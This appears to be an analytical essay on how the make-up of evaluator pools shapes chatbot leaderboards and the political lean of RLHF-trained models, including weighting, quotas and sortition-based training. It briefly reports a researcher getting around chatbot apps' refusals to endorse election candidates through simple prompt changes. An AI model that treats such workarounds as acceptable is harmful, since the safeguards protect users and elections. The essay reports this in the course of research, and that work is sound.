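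One-sided answers were also concentrated in a few subjects. Models gave them 21.5% of the time when a prompt asked for a value judgement, such as which side is right in a war, and 16.4% of the time when it was about Chinese politics and history, including the Tiananmen Square protests and the status of Taiwan. The prompts about China also accounted for most of the refusals. The three models that took sides most often, Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-30B, all came from Chinese companies. Much of this evidence therefore concerns how a few models handle particular disputes, and may have little to do with the disagreements between American parties.

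Jung and colleagues report that one-sided answers won 54% of 81 decided battles, with a p-value of 0.25. This p-value matches a one-sided test on 44 wins: if voters had no preference, one-sided answers would win at least 44 battles about a quarter of the time. A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that voters dislike one-sided answers, gives a p-value of about 0.5.

This is a null result, but 81 battles are too few to reliably detect anything but a very strong preference. With a sample this size, one-sided answers would need a true win rate of about 66% to have an 80% chance of producing a significant result. Detecting a true win rate of 54% with the same reliability would take about 1,200 decided battles.

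Kimi K2 fell 16 places on these prompts compared with its overall rank, the largest drop of any model. It also took a side in about 30% of its battles, the highest rate. But one-sided answers as a whole won slightly more often than they lost, so voters punishing it for taking sides may not explain the drop. The drop could be largely luck. The 53 models averaged only 44 answers each on these prompts, so a typical win rate would have a standard error of at least seven percentage points. Jung and colleagues note that Kimi K2's sample was small. The largest of 53 changes in rank is also likely to be exaggerated by chance.

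The mechanism behind Jung and colleagues' warning about dominant groups is plausible. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's results suggest that Democrats and Republicans rate slanted answers differently, so a pool with too many members of either party should favor answers that lean their way. But the Arena data don't include the voters' politics, and the labels record only whether an answer took a side, not which side it took. Even if one-sided answers had won 80% of their battles, that wouldn't have shown that any group was responsible.

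If researchers labelled which side of a dispute each answer favoured, they could see which way the pool of voters leaned by checking which side's answers won more often. They would still need to know who the voters were to tell whether the lean came from an over-represented group or from a view that most people share.

Any distortion on these prompts would also have very little effect on the overall leaderboard, because they make up only 0.9% of the judgements. If an over-represented group raised a model's win rate on them by 12.7 points, as in the earlier example with A-users and B-users, the model's overall win rate would rise by about 0.11 points, which is less than one Elo point. The same distortion would be much more worrying in a leaderboard that covers only political questions, or in a reward model that a company uses to train answers to them.

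### Disagreement within groups

A person's group is usually a weak predictor of how she will vote on a particular pair of answers. In Prabhakaran and colleagues' chatbot safety study, even the white men, who agreed with each other more than with outsiders, were much closer to chance than to perfect agreement.

But a difference between groups can change a ranking even if it explains very little of how individuals vote. Suppose two groups each make up half the population, and the population as a whole is evenly split between X and Y. The share of the variation in votes that lies between the groups is then the square of the gap between X's win rates in the two groups. If one group prefers X 70% of the time and the other 30%, the gap is 0.4, so 16% of the variation lies between the groups and 84% within them. The last column shows how far the pooled win rate would move if the first group cast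 81.8% of the votes, as A-users did earlier.

| First group prefers X | Second group prefers X | Variation between the groups | Error in X's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 16% | 12.7 points |
| 60% | 40% | 4% | 6.4 points |
| 55% | 45% | 1% | 3.2 points |

In the last row, group membership explains only 1% of the variation. Yet when the population is evenly split, X wins 53.2% of the pool's votes and leads by about 22 Elo points. Disagreement within each group doesn't cancel this error, no matter how many votes the platform collects.

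Comparing only the groups that a platform records can understate how much people disagree. PRISM's participants differed widely over whether a model should share their values. Party labels might not capture that difference, since both parties may include people who want a model to share their values and people who want it to explain things neutrally. If people who want a model to share their values vote more often than everyone else, they could dominate a ranking even in a pool with the right number of Democrats and Republicans.

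## Whose opinions the trained models express

Companies train models on evaluators' comparisons, so a group with too much influence in the pool could affect what a chatbot tells millions of people who never took part. Most research on this measures the opinions a finished model expresses and looks for groups that share them. A few experiments train the same model on different evaluators' comparisons and check whether the results differ, which gives better evidence that the evaluators influence the model's opinions.

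### Before and after feedback training

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues used the representativeness score described earlier to compare nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with groups in the US population. Four were base models, trained only on internet text. The companies had also trained the other five with human feedback.

The base models were closest to people with low incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's later feedback-trained models were closest to liberals and to people with high incomes and more education. The table compares OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-003, its latest feedback-trained model in the study. A score of 1 would be a perfect match.

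| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The later model, text-davinci-003, matches all these groups worse than davinci does. It matches liberals best because their score fell least. The scores fell partly because text-davinci-003 typically gave one option a probability above 99%, while real groups are divided. For example, its approval of Joe Biden was above 99%, which Santurkar and colleagues describe as close to a caricature of liberal opinion. This concentration on one option resembles the preference collapse described earlier.

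Feedback training didn't always move models towards liberals' opinions. Among the five ideological groups in the study, OpenAI's small text-ada-001 was closest to conservatives, and text-davinci-001 was narrowly closest to moderates. AI21's feedback-trained model was also closest to moderates. Even text-davinci-003 was closer to conservatives on religion.

The shift in OpenAI's later models roughly fits the demographics the company published for the evaluators of InstructGPT, an earlier model trained on human feedback. Those evaluators were mostly young, White or Southeast Asian, and college-educated, and almost none were 65 or older. But Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that their method identified the evaluators, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed who evaluated its commercial models.

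All nine models matched the opinions of people over 65 poorly, including the base models, which had received no feedback from evaluators. A shortage of older evaluators therefore can't have created the mismatch, though it may have left it uncorrected.

### What reward models favour

The reward model learns most directly from evaluators, so it should show their influence more clearly than a finished chatbot. The seven publicly available reward models that Elle tested, mostly between July and September 2024, best matched the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education. People earning under $30,000 also ranked high for agreement with the models, while people with more extreme political views ranked low. This pattern is nearly the opposite of that in OpenAI's later models, which reflected the opinions of wealthy, educated people.

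The method may explain some of the difference. Elle converted rewards into probabilities, so a reward model that hardly distinguishes between the options produces a nearly even distribution of answers. Suppose one group splits 50–50 on a yes-or-no question and another splits 80–20. A model that gives both answers the same reward scores 1 for the first group and 0.7 for the second. A group can therefore score high because it is divided rather than because the reward model shares its views.

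Elle also tried describing the target group in the prompt, for instance by asking the model to answer as a woman would. This had very little effect, and most of the models matched the target group better without the description. A developer who finds that a reward model favours one group probably can't correct this just by telling the model whom to represent.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested for political lean more directly. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic, and scored them with three reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. All three gave left-leaning statements higher rewards on average. Larger models leaned further left, but the three also differed in their training data and methods, so size may not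 explain the difference.

Both studies include UltraRM and a reward model that the OpenAssistant project built on the language model DeBERTa. Yet one study describes reward models as left-leaning, and the other describes them as closest to less educated Southerners. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Elle's survey questions also cover subjects such as science and personal relationships, and people in the South don't all hold right-wing views. But it would be risky to guess who the evaluators were from either description alone.

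Fulay and colleagues then used facts instead of human preferences to train three sizes of a base model called Pythia to give high rewards to true statements and low rewards to false ones. The four datasets contained claims about people and things drawn from Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to elicit false answers, and obvious facts written by AI models. None of the datasets recorded which political answers evaluators preferred. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the resulting reward model still favoured left-leaning statements.

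Political content in the datasets doesn't seem to be the cause. Fulay and colleagues found it in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training. To test whether true statements and left-leaning ones share some feature of style, such as using "not" less often, they also trained a much simpler model that could learn only from short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the AI-written facts, so style may explain the lean there. But its results on the other three datasets had no clear relationship to those of the Pythia models.

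The lean also varied by topic. The reward models trained on facts favoured the left most strongly on labour unions, but the right on taxes and the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the base models may have learned from internet text which side holds which positions on highly politicised issues. They couldn't establish where the overall lean came from. GPT-3.5 may also have made the left-leaning statements sound more factual, in which case a model trained on facts would favour them for reasons unrelated to their politics.

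### Training the same models on different evaluators

A direct test is to change only the evaluators. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, recruited 1,095 people, about half from the United States and half from Germany. Each person rated five answers on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

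All the prompts concerned gender, and many were hostile, such as questions that insulted women. The answers came from a model without safety filters, which the researchers sometimes told to answer like a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or someone promoting equality. This produced a wide range of answers. Everyone drew from the same set, so differences between groups can't come from people writing different questions.

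Raters disagreed about 85% of the answers. The abstract reports that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, and that conservatives rated them 27.9% higher on emotional awareness than liberals did. In the extended version's detailed results, however, 27.9% is the figure for sensitivity, and the figure for emotional awareness is 27%. The percentages comparing groups are differences in odds, which makes the gaps sound larger than they are. If half of women called an answer toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that about 45% of men did.

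Ali and colleagues then used direct preference optimization to train separate copies of seven small models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on ratings from different groups. Each group in a comparison supplied the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, graded the trained models' answers, with these average results:

- Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings.
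- Models trained on White people's ratings scored 4.6 points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on Black people's ratings.
- Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's ratings.

The paper's introduction gives these differences as 5.0, 4.7 and 3.4 points, but the discrepancies are too small to matter. All three differences were statistically significant. Evaluators' judgements do pass into models, at least under these conditions.

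The direction of the results is surprising at first, because conservatives and Black participants rated the original answers higher for emotional awareness. A likely explanation is that stricter raters change a model more, because it learns to avoid the answers they mark down, and lenient raters mark down few. The toxicity result also fits this explanation, since women were the stricter raters.

The scores don't show which group trained the better model. GPT-4o-mini may grade more like liberal or White raters, in which case a higher score partly reflects agreement with them. Ali and colleagues checked 50 of its grades against two human experts and found 85% agreement, but this doesn't rule out a bias the experts shared. Having conservatives and liberals grade both sets of models would be more informative. The study also measured tone, not political opinions, so it doesn't show that liberal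 evaluators make a model favour higher taxes.

Each of these models learned from only one group's ratings, while a real pool mixes both. If the effect is proportional to a group's share of the ratings, raising liberals' share from 50% to 81.8%, as with the A-users earlier, would raise the emotional awareness score by about 1.6 points. That would be hard to notice in conversation. The effect could be larger on questions that divide liberals and conservatives more sharply.

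### Keeping disagreement in the training data

The same study compared several ways of combining toxicity ratings from different people. The table gives the average reduction in toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the untrained models.

| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority vote for each answer | 0.158 |
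| One person's rating for each answer | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the figures don't clearly support the second, because averaging also reduces each answer's ratings to a single number and did almost as well as keeping them all.

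A simpler explanation is that majority voting works badly with so few raters, about three per answer on average. Two people who disagree always tie, as do three people who choose three different points on the scale, and the researchers broke ties at random. The "majority" was therefore often one person's rating, which would explain why majority voting did barely better than using a single rater. Keeping only unanimous answers left roughly 260 of the 1,761, so the models trained on them had very little training data.

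### From a model's lean to its evaluators

People often infer from a left-leaning model that its evaluators were left-leaning too. This inference is weaker the more often a balanced pool would produce a model with the same lean. Suppose someone initially thinks a company's pool is equally likely to have been balanced or left-leaning, and that a left-leaning pool produces a left-leaning model 95% of the time. If a balanced pool does so only 20% of the time, finding that the model leans left raises the probability of a left-leaning pool from 50% to 83%. If a balanced pool does so 90% of the time, the probability rises only to 51%.

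Nobody knows the true figure for a balanced pool, but it could be high, because most of Fulay and colleagues' reward models leaned left without learning from anyone's political preferences. Part of the lean may therefore come from the text used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. That text can't easily account for all of the lean, because the base models that Santurkar and colleagues tested were closest to moderates. Pretraining may teach a model to associate certain political positions with accurate or educated writing, and later training may then bring out those positions by rewarding that kind of writing.

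Pretraining text can also include answers from other chatbots. The Decoder suggests this as one reason Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, often gives left-leaning answers despite Musk's promise of an "anti-woke" alternative. If that is right, a company could recruit a balanced pool of evaluators and still train a model that reflects the preferences of a competitor's evaluators.

Written guidelines are another possible cause. Evaluators may choose an answer because it follows the company's rules, not because they agree with it. A pool of only Democrats could train a fairly neutral model if the company told them to prefer answers that present both sides, while a politically balanced pool told to prefer answers that follow the scientific consensus could train a model that seems left-leaning on climate change. Some companies also train models directly on written principles. Ali and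 colleagues cite Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, and object that it bypasses human disagreement by fixing the principles in advance.

Developers' technical choices also change how much a model learns from the same evaluators. Ali and colleagues trained models to be both less toxic and more emotionally aware, using the same ratings but two algorithms. Direct preference optimization reduced toxicity by 0.159. Group relative policy optimization, which compares several of a model's own answers and reinforces the better ones, reduced it by only 0.020. The gap between the algorithms was about four times the gap between models trained on women's and men's ratings. Someone comparing two companies' models could easily mistake an effect like this for a difference between the companies' evaluators.

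### Why current chatbots lean differently

Chatbots from different companies now give quite different answers to the same political questions. In the Washington Post test mentioned earlier, from June 2026, the share of answers containing only left-leaning arguments ranged from 7% to 80%:

| Chatbot | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
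| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

The companies may have used very different evaluators, but they also differ in training data, guidelines and methods, and the test can't separate these causes. Developers also don't always get the political lean they want. Gab, a right-wing social media platform, says it built its chatbot Arya on conservative principles, yet Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. This is unlikely to be because Gab recruited left-wing evaluators.

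Grok gave only right-leaning arguments on transgender rights, matching Musk's public position, even though it leaned left more often than right overall. The Decoder infers that somebody at the company adjusted the model on certain topics. That is plausible, though the answers alone can't rule out other explanations.

IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a study of the 2026 US midterm elections by Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. Convovo asked two models to name a candidate in nearly 500 congressional and gubernatorial races. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans 92% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats 97% of the time. The two models named the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races.

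The researchers used the developer interface to query the models and told them not to hedge or list both sides. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to choose when asked the same question. OpenAI argues that the study therefore doesn't reflect what ChatGPT users experience. Parikh replies that simple changes to the prompt got around the apps' safeguards and that the same biases could affect broader conversations about the election.

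OpenAI's objection is fair when the 97% figure is used to describe typical ChatGPT answers. A forced choice can also make a weak preference look strong. If a model slightly favours the Democrat in every race and always picks the candidate it favours, it will name a Democrat every time. The test can still reveal a preference that the app's refusals hide. Those refusals may come from evaluators who rewarded caution, from written rules, or from instructions added to the app.

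Parikh then repeated the test on 30 races with internet search turned off and the candidates' names supplied. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined to choose in five races. Grok, which had leaned Republican with search on, refused to choose in 27 races and picked Democrats in the other three. Parikh concludes that training mostly determined GPT-6.1 Sol's answers, while Grok's depended on what it searched for and which sources it found.

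With search on, Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. It searched more often for candidates' views on immigration, taxes and crime, while OpenAI's model searched more often for their views on healthcare and abortion. Evaluators could have influenced these habits by rewarding answers that used certain searches or sources. But search played a role in Grok's 92%, so that figure can't be attributed directly to Republican evaluators. For OpenAI's model, the result suggests that training produced the lean, but doesn't show which part of training did.

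### How far the wording affects the result

Before asking what caused a lean in a model's opinions, researchers need to check that the lean doesn't depend on how they asked the question. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) had models imitate real survey participants from Chile, France and Brazil and choose between pairs of policy proposals. Swapping the order in each pair changed 12% to 31% of the models' choices, depending on the model and country.

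The prompts gave each participant's position on a numerical left–right scale, but at first didn't say which end was which. Adding labels for the extreme left and extreme right changed 20% to 28% of Qwen3-32B's choices. For Chile, the correlation between the model's political divisions and those of real people rose from −0.44 to +0.41. Without the labels, the model had tended to put left-wing and right-wing participants on the wrong sides of an issue.

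The figures show that a result from a single prompt can be misleading, though they don't directly measure how unstable a chatbot's own political answers are, because these models were imitating other people. Santurkar and colleagues reduced this risk by rewording their prompts and changing the order of the options, and their main findings held up. A political lean that appears under many wordings, with search on and off, is more likely to be something the model learned in training.

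To find out whether evaluators caused such a lean, a company could train several copies of one base model with the same prompts, guidelines and algorithm, varying only the evaluators. Ali and colleagues' experiment comes close to this, but a political version would need questions on subjects such as taxes and abortion, and evaluators from more than one side. The company should also train two copies on different random samples of the same group, to measure how much copies differ by chance. If copies trained on Democrats' and Republicans' judgments differ no more than that, the lean probably comes from something the copies share, such as the base model or the guidelines.

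## Changing who is counted

A company with a skewed evaluator pool can keep the Bradley–Terry model and change how much each person's judgements count. Dividing each person's contribution by the number of judgements they gave keeps people who gave more judgements from having more influence. Weighting groups to match their population shares corrects for self-selection between those groups. Recruiting by quota or lottery is meant to prevent that self-selection before anyone gives a judgement.

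### Counting people instead of votes

Weighting each judgement by 1/N, where N is the number of judgements its evaluator gave, makes one person's 500 votes together count as much as another's single vote. In the earlier example, this lowers the A-users' influence from 81.8% to 60%. The rest of their excess comes from self-selection, which the weighting doesn't affect. On a platform where voters write their own questions, the weighting also reduces the influence of heavy voters' favourite subjects.

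Counting every annotator equally, instead of every comparison, changes little if the annotators who make the most comparisons judge much as everyone else does. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calculated averages for 44 cases both ways, and the results differed by less than one point in each category.

Weighting votes so that every person counts equally can also make the result much less precise. Suppose 50 people vote once, another 50 vote 99 times each, and all 100 have the same tastes. Counting every vote equally gives a win rate with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Counting every person equally raises it to about 3.6, because half the result now depends on 50 single votes. Capping each person's influence instead of equalizing it would preserve more of the precision.

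The platform also has to recognise returning voters. If every account counts equally, someone who spreads her votes over ten accounts gets ten times the influence, which she wouldn't if every vote counted equally.

### Weights, quotas and lotteries

To correct for self-selection, a platform can give each member of a group a weight equal to the group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. In the example, each A-user gets a weight of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and each B-user gets 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. Combined with dividing, this brings X's win rate back to the true 50%. Post-stratification, described earlier, applies the same idea to scores.

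Quotas instead fix how many people from each group can take part. HUMAINE's quotas made small groups large enough to measure, so when Petrova and colleagues weighted the results to match the population, they mostly scaled those groups' influence down. But participants could join several rounds of data collection, so quotas on people don't guarantee equal participation.

Citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people deliberate on public policy, select their members by lottery, subject to quotas. Organisers usually invite thousands of people at random, then draw a panel from those who volunteer. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, explain that some groups, such as college graduates, are more likely to accept the invitation. Correcting this imbalance with quotas gives volunteers unequal chances of selection. If 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates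 volunteer for a panel that needs five of each, a graduate has a 6.25% chance of being selected and a non-graduate has a 25% chance.

With several overlapping quotas, a careless procedure can make them far more unequal than necessary. One assembly had 1,727 volunteers for 110 places, an average chance of 6.4%. The selection method that the Sortition Foundation, a British organiser of assemblies, used at the time gave some of them a chance of 0.03% or less. Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm, LEXIMIN, raised the lowest chance to 2.6%. It makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on:

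1. Start with a short list of panels that meet every quota.
2. Find the fairest lottery over the panels on the list.
3. Search for another valid panel that would make the lottery fairer, and add it to the list.
4. Repeat until no panel would improve the lottery, then draw one panel at random.

LEXIMIN makes the draw fairer to the people who volunteered, but it doesn't affect who volunteers. *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a post on Equality by Lot, a blog about choosing representatives by lot, describes quotas as only "supposedly" compensating for unrepresentative volunteers.

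### Training on a panel drawn by lot

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied LEXIMIN to the people whose judgements train a language model, a method they call Democratic Preference Optimization. They used PRISM, the dataset that links ratings to profiles of the raters, and compared the scores each person gave to different answers at the same point in a conversation. They treated any difference in score as a preference, so 51 against 50 counted the same as 90 against 10. This produced 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 people.

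The lottery draws panels of 145 people that match US adults on seven attributes: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share of the panel must be within a tenth of its share of the population, so a group that makes up 20% of the population must make up between 18% and 22% of the panel. No larger panel could meet all the quotas.

Let L_i be the average direct preference optimization loss over person i's comparisons, which is smaller the more strongly the model favours the answers she preferred. Taking an average divides by the number of comparisons she supplied, so everyone counts equally. If S is the panel and k is its size, the hard panel objective is

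hard(S) = (1/k) × Σ L_i, summed over everyone in S

The hard panel method draws one panel and trains the model only on its members' comparisons. The soft panel method uses everyone's comparisons but weights each person by π_i, her chance of being on the panel:

soft = (Σ π_i L_i) / (Σ π_i), summed over the whole pool

The soft objective equals the average of the hard objective over the panels the lottery might draw. Let z_i be 1 if person i is on the panel and 0 otherwise. The hard objective is (1/k) × Σ z_i L_i, summed over the whole pool. The average of z_i over the lottery is π_i, so the average objective is (1/k) × Σ π_i L_i. Every panel has k members, so the z_i always add up to k, and so do their averages, the π_i. Replacing k with Σ π_i gives the soft objective.

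Suppose the pool has three graduates and one non-graduate, and a panel must contain one of each. The non-graduate is always on the panel, while each graduate has a one in three chance. The soft objective divides these chances by the panel size, 2, so it gives half its weight to the non-graduate and a sixth to each graduate. A hard panel gives half to the non-graduate and half to whichever graduate the lottery picks. If that graduate has unusual views, those views get half the weight in training the hard-panel model, instead of a sixth.

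The two objectives are equal on average for any given model, but training on different panels would produce different models. Training on the soft objective therefore doesn't necessarily produce the average of those models.

### What happened when they tried it

Sana and colleagues trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. As baselines, they also trained the same models on all PRISM comparisons without weighting them, and on a subset that PRISM's creators had marked as representative of the US.

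They tested the models against 75 principles that an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, had compiled from proposals and votes by about 1,000 US adults. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, 3,000 in all. It then ranked the answers from the five versions of each Llama model five times per question, with the answers presented in random order. The table gives each version's average Borda score, which runs from 0 (always ranked last) to 4 (always ranked first).

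| Training data | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| US subset | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

At the largest size, the hard-panel model won 61.8% of comparisons against the unweighted model, and the soft-panel model won only 52.0% (confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%). Six ways of pooling GPT-5.2's rankings put the five versions in the same order, but these are not independent tests, because they all used the same rankings. Sana and colleagues conclude that a more representative panel brings a model closer to the values of a representative public.

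The hard panel did much better than the soft panel, though in theory a typical hard panel shouldn't, because the soft objective is the average of the hard one and draws on ten times as many comparisons. Repetition may explain the gap. Every model had 3,538 training steps, enough to go through the full dataset twice. The hard panel supplied only 5,737 comparisons, so its model went through them about 20 times, and the model trained on the US subset went through its data about 12 times. The starting models had no training in conversation, and the extra repetition may simply have made them better at answering questions.

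Sana and colleagues partly checked this by training the hard-panel and US-subset models for fewer steps, so they changed about as much as the others. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly. But these models still went through their data about 12 and 7 times, respectively. A better control would be to train on data from 145 people drawn at random without quotas, for the same number of steps. None of the five versions did this.

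The hard-panel result also comes from a single draw of the lottery. The researchers computed the confidence intervals by resampling GPT-5.2's rankings, so the intervals don't measure how much the scores would vary with another 145 people. Training on ten panels would show whether the result depended on a lucky draw.

The soft panel's smaller gain is less vulnerable to these problems, because its model and the unweighted model trained on the same data for the same number of passes. But the soft objective makes two changes to the unweighted one. It counts people equally, and it weights them by their chance of selection. The gain could therefore come entirely from the first change, which reduces the influence of people who supplied many comparisons.

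GPT-5.2's five rankings were fairly consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.78, but that doesn't show that people would agree with them. The 75 principles are also a weak test of how a model handles contested questions, because they were chosen by vote and probably favour ideas that most participants could accept. A model could satisfy all of them and still handle abortion or taxes in a way that half the country dislikes.

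### Who stands in for whom

Only 56 of the 145 people on the hard panel were in the United States, 27 were in the UK, and most of the rest were in other countries. Sana and colleagues accepted this to make the pool larger, but it means a religious British pensioner might represent religious American pensioners, whose views could be quite different. Yet the panel's model scored higher against principles written by Americans than the model trained on the US subset did. Perhaps nationality matters little for these principles, or perhaps the test can't detect the difference.

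The quotas also apply to one attribute at a time. A panel that is half men and half women, and half graduates and half non-graduates, could meet all four quotas even if every woman had a degree and none of the men did. People who answered "Other" or "Prefer not to say" had no quota.

The seven quotas don't include politics, which is the most serious omission for contested questions. The magazine Reason reports that 76% of Trump voters but only 54% of Harris voters would tolerate speech that offends minorities. If the population were evenly split between these voters, average support would be 65%. If a panel met all seven quotas but 65% of these voters on it had chosen Harris, it would show support of 61.7%, an error of 3.3 points. On a question that divided the two groups by 60 points instead of 22, the same imbalance would cause an error of 9 points.

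Matching religion, ethnicity and education should also bring the panel's politics somewhat closer to the population's, because these attributes are related to how Americans vote. But polling research suggests this isn't enough. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, studied more than 30,000 interviews with people who had chosen to join online survey panels. The three companies that supplied the participants were asked to meet the same demographic quotas, yet the results differed from high-quality government surveys by an average of 8.4 percentage points across 24 questions.

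The best weighting method reduced this error only to about 6 points. The choice of variables mattered much more than the statistical method. Weighting by demographics alone hardly changed the balance between Democrats and Republicans. When Mercer and colleagues added political variables, such as party affiliation and voter registration, estimated support for the Affordable Care Act fell from 51% to 46%. On questions about political engagement, demographic weighting reduced an average error of 22.3 points by 2.9 points, while demographic and political variables together reduced it by 11.7.

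Larger samples hardly helped. With one common method, increasing the number of interviews from 2,000 to 8,000 narrowed the margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average error stayed at 6.3 points.

The interviews date from 2016 and asked people about their lives, so the errors may be larger or smaller when people judge AI answers. Mercer and colleagues also didn't test hierarchical models like HUMAINE's, though these can't correct for unrecorded attributes either.

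Random recruitment avoids part of the problem. *The Accuracy of Measurements with Probability and Nonprobability Survey Samples* compared US surveys on 40 benchmark variables. Random samples were the most accurate, despite a substantial fall in response rates, and volunteer online panels were the least accurate, with or without demographic weighting. A citizens' assembly at least begins with random invitations, whereas Sana and colleagues drew their panel from people who had already joined an online study.

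### The price of large weights

Heavy weights make a result depend on very few people. Suppose a pool of 1,000 evaluators has 950 A-users and 50 B-users, while the population is split evenly between the two. To restore the balance, each A-user gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and each B-user gets 0.5/0.05, or 10. One B-user who clicks the wrong button then moves the result by one percentage point.

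The formula for the effective number of evaluators also works for weights:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (950 × 0.53² + 50 × 10²) ≈ 190

The weighted pool is therefore about as precise as 190 people drawn evenly from the population. If each person votes once and opinion is split nearly evenly, weighting raises the margin of error from 3.1 to 7.1 percentage points. Recruiting 500 people from each group would have kept the margin at 3.1 points with the same number of evaluators and no weights.

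Weighting is worthwhile only if the groups disagree enough. If A-users prefer X 70% of the time and B-users 30% of the time, the unweighted result is 68% when it should be 50%, and removing that 18-point error easily justifies a larger standard error. But if the figures are 52% and 48%, the unweighted result is off by only 1.8 points. Weighting removes that error but raises the standard error from 1.6 points to 3.6, so the weighted result will usually be further from the truth. Weighting starts to improve accuracy when the gap between the groups exceeds about 7 points.

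Developers can also cap the weights, as Sana and colleagues suggest. In this example, a cap of 5 would make the result more stable but leave B-users with less than half the influence. A platform should choose the cap before it sees which cap would rank its preferred model first.

Weighting can't represent a group with no participants, because any weight multiplied by zero is zero. Mercer and colleagues note that more than a tenth of Americans didn't use the internet at the time of writing, so no online panel could include them. Merging an absent group with a similar one makes the calculation possible but assumes that the two groups think alike.

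The same assumption applies within groups. Suppose the half of B-users who would never join an evaluation project prefer X 60% of the time, and the half who would join prefer it 30% of the time, so the true figure for the group is 45%. Weighting the participants up to the group's full population share treats the absent half as if they also preferred X 30% of the time. If A-users make up the other half of the population and prefer X 70% of the time, the weighted result is 50% when it should be 57.5%, and no one could detect the error from the votes.

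### Which population to match

A company must choose a target population before it can set weights or quotas, and the choice depends on what it wants from its evaluators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for evaluators. In one, they apply the designers' preferences to more cases than the designers have time to judge. OpenAI described its work on InstructGPT this way, and it preferred evaluators who agreed with its researchers. It doesn't matter for this purpose that the pool differs from the public.

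Evaluators may instead provide evidence. The company needs experts to judge whether a drug dose is correct. For questions about what might harm people, Coyne recommends a diverse pool, because people in different situations notice different harms. Such a pool doesn't have to be representative. It might include ten wheelchair users out of 100 people, far more than their share of the population, because they know about problems that others overlook. But if the company wants to know what the community finds offensive, the pool should usually match the community.

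Lastly, evaluators may have the authority to decide. Coyne recommends this for political controversies, where reasonable people still disagree, and argues that the evaluators should be a random, representative group whose decisions bind the company. Removing evaluators who disagree with the company's staff would defeat the purpose.

Someone must still decide whom the group should represent. A company might choose its users, since they read the answers and often pay for them. But people who dislike a chatbot's answers tend to stop using it, so a panel of current users will favour whatever the chatbot already does. Citizens of one country are easier to sample because a census describes them, but choosing only them excludes users abroad. Choosing everyone affected would include people who never use the chatbot, such as a politician it describes inaccurately. No census covers that population,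 and people in the largest countries could outvote everyone else.

Consider whether a chatbot should write a speech supporting same-sex relationships. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank, asked people in 33 countries in October 2024 which kinds of statement should be allowed. According to Reason, 83% of Harris voters and 78% of Trump voters would allow statements supporting homosexual relationships, so a US panel might approve the speech by about 80% to 20%. Overall support for free speech was lowest in Muslim-majority countries and the Global South. Suppose only 30% would approve the speech in a second country with four times as many adults but fewer users of the chatbot.

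| Target population | Share from the first country | Would approve the speech |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens of the first country | 100% | 80% |
| The chatbot's users | 70% | 65% |
| All adults in both countries | 20% | 40% |

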